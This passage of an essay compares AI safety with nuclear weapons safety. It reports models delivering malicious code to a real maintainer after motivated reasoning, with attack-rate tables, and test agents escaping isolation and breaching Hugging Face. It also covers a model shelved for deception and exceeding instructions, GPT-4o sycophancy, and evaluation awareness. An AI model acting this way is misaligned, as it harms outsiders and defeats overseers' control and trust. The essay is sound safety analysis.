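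Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they didn't have the training data to check.

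They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
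| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles that a more capable model might overcome, so its score is weak evidence that it respects limits.

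### Persistence and respect for limits

Users want an agent to keep working when its first attempts fail. UK AISI lists this persistence among the causes of the incident. If a task has no permitted solution, an agent that keeps searching will eventually have only forbidden options left. It should then stop and report that it cannot finish. Stopping would not violate the always requirement, because that requirement covers only legitimate work. Similarly, a launch crew without a valid order does its job by not firing.

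Unclear limits are harder to follow. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure will abandon work it was allowed to do, but one that always continues may attack a stranger. More capable agents can make the second error more often because fewer obstacles stop them. The attack rate rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, and from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

The best evidence that developers can train for both qualities comes from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that it equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 percent of the simulated runs. Weaker cyberattack skills therefore do not explain its restraint. But the simulations counted unsanctioned actions, so they give little evidence on whether the more restrained agents also gave up too soon on permitted work.

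The newer models may also have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs, and the later Claude models raised it much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute says it cannot rule out test awareness. Its caution is justified, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test has not met the never requirement.

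Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. It might attack less often if it thought the targets were real, so its 32 percent attack rate could be too high. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming that he was simulated, which is a good reason not to dismiss such results.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. A better estimate would help show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

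Testers can add barriers that do not depend on the model's restraint. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. The pause delayed some tests by about two months, and restricting internet access may make tests less realistic, since a human attacker would not face that restriction.

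## Readiness and safety inside AI companies

UK AISI is a public body, so it lost no customers when it paused its tests, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. For the company, the "always" requirement means having a capable model ready when people want it, and the "never" requirement means not releasing or running a model that could do serious harm.

### Lessons from nuclear history

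People who work on AI safety have drawn on the nuclear record at least since Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013). Some took a warning from it, because engineers had quoted one-in-a-million risks on little evidence and then trusted their own figures. Others also found some encouragement, because governments spent heavily on locks and two-person rules even though these could make weapons harder to use, and a few stubborn engineers changed how the laboratories designed warheads. Skeptics replied that accidents at nuclear power stations are a closer parallel, since chatbots aren't built to destroy cities. The purposes do differ, but weapon safety also involves preventing accidents, such as a bomb going off in a burning aircraft.

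Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, looked at engineering methods instead of history. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that could do nearly any job a capable person can. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, previously worked as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought AI safety researchers were very foolish to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields.

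As Byrnes describes those practices, engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and what heat, vibration and other stresses it must survive. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of each part. They then compare large amounts of test data with the predictions, so a mismatch can reveal something they overlooked even if the device passed. Finally, they inspect each part during assembly and, where possible, test the whole device in realistic conditions.

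Byrnes thinks nobody can yet apply these practices to AGI. A sensor has to report one quantity within a known margin of error, but nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a new kind of company, because the AI would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Yet he also calls these practices the bare minimum, because the first time such AIs had a chance to seize lasting power, they would have to behave well without a trial run. He does not know how to close this gap, and he thinks AI companies lack the ability, the culture, the time and generally even the desire to do such rigorous work.

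### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

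Before OpenAI released the update, the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so nobody could measure the behavior that concerned them. The company released the update based on the users' response and later admitted that this decision was "the wrong call". It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

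People at OpenAI who doubted the decision to go ahead had only their judgment to set against the figures supporting it. Critics of the SRAM-A missile were at a similar disadvantage. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, but the missile stayed on alert bombers for 16 years after officials first heard the warnings.

OpenAI also promised to block a release over deception or made-up facts, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if users liked the model. It had previously used its tests for these behaviors mostly to track progress, not to stop a release.

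### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's main safety rules, set out in its Preparedness Framework, define thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and require safeguards when a model reaches one. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

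Without these conditions, each company could lower its standards to match the others. Even with them, the least careful company determines how low the others' standards can fall. The condition about overall risk may also be easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on sale, a second may add only a little risk and a third even less. Several companies could then relax their rules in turn, each correctly judging that it adds little risk, even though these small increases could add up.

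Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks from its models, with outside review of some of the reports.

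The OpenAI rules were also vague about how much evidence a safeguard needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the framework did not specify a level of assurance and so was not much of a commitment. The critic added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at the highest threshold, Critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. People responsible for the company's commercial success therefore make the first decision on whether a safeguard is good enough. The nuclear review system had a similar weakness, because the armed service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed the weapon's safety.

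### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI had to address the Critical threshold sooner than expected under the 2025 rules. In the summer of 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were taking an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and targeted Hugging Face without being told to. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

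On August 7, OpenAI also decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had responded by stopping reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it was published, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check its safeguards. OpenAI argued that developing and testing such models inside the company had become riskier, so monitoring and security had to improve before training continued. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

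On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

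Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, just after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

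Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, gave a reason for the delay that comes close to the always/never dilemma. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. UK AISI had listed persistence among the causes of the July incident.

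The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, and it fits the promise the company made after the GPT-4o update. But the loss was limited, because customers could keep using earlier models and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that month, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

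The Next Web questioned whether the August slowdown could hold under commercial pressure. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company but objected that no private company should be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The SRAM-A case supports him only in part, because an elected government controlled that missile and was still slow to act. Public authority over release decisions would give outsiders a say, but it would not guarantee a quick or cautious decision.

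### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, an Anthropic customer, wanted Claude to be available for any use. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (The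 Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument resembles General Lemnitzer's fear that coded locks could leave American troops unable to fire. A military that relies on a company's model has a similar reason to worry if the company can change or withhold it.

However, an elected president wanted the locks on nuclear weapons, whereas Anthropic is a private company that sought to restrict an elected government. The always requirement is about orders from a legitimate authority, and the Pentagon can argue that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on such orders.

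The never requirement supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance. A weapon that chooses its own targets could kill the wrong people by mistake, which is the kind of error the never requirement forbids. Mass surveillance could be harmful even if the model worked perfectly and every order was genuine, and nuclear locks and switches do not protect against valid but harmful orders either.

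The dispute may also affect other suppliers. Kennedy held back new deployments to the allies until plans for locks were under way, which gave the military a reason to accept the locks. If a government penalizes a company for asking for limits, the company's competitors have a reason not to ask for limits themselves.

### Costs, measurements and secrecy

OpenAI's new safety monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors. The company said it would not pass this cost directly to customers,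 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The Energy Department and the armed services shared the costs of safer warheads, whereas an AI company both pays for its safeguards and loses the sales when it delays a model, and can weigh the two in one decision. This may help explain why OpenAI acted within weeks. But some of the harm from an accident can fall on outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the people who lived near bomber bases, so a company may still spend less on safety than the public would want.

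Companies also measure usefulness more easily than safety. They can count users and compare test scores every day, but they usually find deception only if they look for it. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools, though it extended the coverage afterwards. SAC could likewise count its ready bombers more easily than the hidden faults in its warheads.

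Secrecy is a problem in both fields, though outsiders know much more about AI. Anyone can test a released model, and many people do, but no private citizen could test a warhead. Outsiders usually cannot test unreleased models, including the one that broke into Hugging Face. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined one of Anthropic's risk reports, it saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

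Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

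A model that is safe because it cannot carry out a serious attack resembles an early nuclear bomb with a removable core. Bombs lost that protection when designers sealed the core inside, and a model loses it as it becomes more capable. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. By September 2026, it could no longer say this of Astra where cyberattacks were concerned.

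The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The nuclear record that Kidder called "perfect" covered weapons that often stayed in service for decades. A good record with last year's AI models may be little evidence that a far more capable model is safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A strong link withstands fire because of its materials and mechanism, which engineers can measure. An AI model learns its behavior in training, and nobody can reliably predict from its internal numbers what it will do in a new situation. A reader replying to Byrnes suggested starting with narrow tasks, such as ensuring that a single response resists a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes answered that such a figure holds only for conditions like those in the test. For example, a car that almost never fails on a warm, dry indoor track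 may fail immediately at high speed in cold rain.

Sandia dealt with a milder version of this problem by making safety depend on a few predictable parts. AI companies can do something similar by putting barriers outside the model. OpenAI now keeps its riskier work isolated from the internet, with controls designed so that a single breach should not open a way out. Unlike a fire acting on a weapon's strong link, however, an AI agent can look for a way around a barrier, and OpenAI's agents did get around the controls that isolated them.

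OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would let the defense grow along with the threat. But if the defending model and the model it defends against had similar training, they might share blind spots, and one cause could defeat both safeguards.

AI developers also have nothing like the Walske criteria. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that no government or international body has settled how much AI risk is acceptable, which leaves companies to decide. For contrast, they cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks people already accept. He thought that in a democracy, technical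 experts should estimate the risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept.

Tests could not show that a warhead met Walske's limits, but the limits gave reviewers a definite standard for judging designs. An Energy Department reviewer could find that the SRAM-A fell short of that standard while its owners were still defending the weapon. When OpenAI says that a model "didn't quite meet the bar", outsiders cannot tell what the bar is or whether it will be the same next time.

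In other respects, AI is easier to make safe, because its everyday failures are visible and developers can learn from them. OpenAI saw within two days of ordinary use that the GPT-4o update was a mistake. Frequent small failures reveal less about the rarest and worst ones, though, because a model might annoy thousands of people before anyone discovers that it can help build a weapon.

A company can also withdraw a model much faster than a government can rebuild a warhead. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas ENDS reached about half the American stockpile in its first 13 years. New models replace old ones within months, so a better safeguard can spread quickly. But a company cannot recall a model after publishing the files needed to run it, or after someone has stolen them. Withdrawal would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model involved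 had never been released.

Customers can punish an AI company for an unsafe product by switching to a competitor. A company whose agent deletes a client's files, for example, may lose the contract. This pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm and notices it. The users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it, and a criminal would not complain about a model that helped with a cyberattack.

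Some safety work also makes a model more useful. OpenAI is training its models to be more honest about what they have done and what they cannot do. A programmer benefits if an agent admits that a repair failed, because otherwise the programmer might not discover the fault until weeks later. This overlap is less common in nuclear weapons. Locks let the United States put bombs in more places, but a strong link doesn't make a warhead work better. The GPT-6.1 decision suggests that usefulness and safety can still conflict in AI, even though developers have more ways to improve both at once than weapon designers do.

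### Is racing a safety measure?

Some developers argue that they must stay ahead to make AI safer. If a careful company slows down, a careless one may build the most powerful models first and set the standards for everyone else. A leading company can also study the newest dangers directly and has more influence on governments. Anthropic used part of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause whatever its rivals did. The reasoning resembles that behind nuclear deterrence, in which governments keep weapons ready partly to make war less likely.

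Whether the argument works depends on the rival. Suppose a careful company and one rival are competing to build a very powerful model. If the careful company rushes, it has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, and its model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it takes its time, these fall to 40 percent and 5 percent. Only the first model to be finished matters in this example. The total risk then depends on how dangerous the rival's model would be:

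| Chance that the rival's model causes a catastrophe | Total risk if the careful company rushes | Total risk if it takes its time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent in either case | 16 percent | 20 percent |
| 12 percent in either case | 10.6 percent | 9.2 percent |
| 30 percent, rising to 45 percent if the careful company rushes | 20.5 percent | 20 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two points the sides need to settle. Racing reduces the risk only if the rival is much more dangerous and would not respond by cutting more corners. A company is poorly placed to judge either point because it profits from racing and probably considers itself more careful than its rival.

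Khlaaf and West reject the argument more broadly. They write mainly about military AI, where they think developers use talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards. They reply that American engineers developed strict risk limits during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. They add that rushing unreliable and insecure systems into defense could defeat the purpose of racing by putting the United States at a disadvantage.

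The historical point is sound but incomplete, because the limits were written long before most of the weapons met them. The doubts about what AI can do have become much less convincing since 2025. The warning about insecure systems remains more convincing, because the leading developers' own agents have broken into systems they were not supposed to enter.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of the racing argument. A leading company slowed down alone and still released a new model in November. But the pauses were short and do not show that a company could stop for a year without losing its position.

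A longer slowdown would probably need several companies to agree. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and support international rules on when development should slow or stop. It also wants governments to change companies' incentives and help the companies monitor one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) identifies several obstacles by comparing AI with nuclear arms control. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development. AI is also digital, its facilities are less conspicuous, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

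Checking an AI agreement would also be harder than checking a nuclear one. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that would reveal in advance whether an AI system is likely to cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts on all sides would accept.
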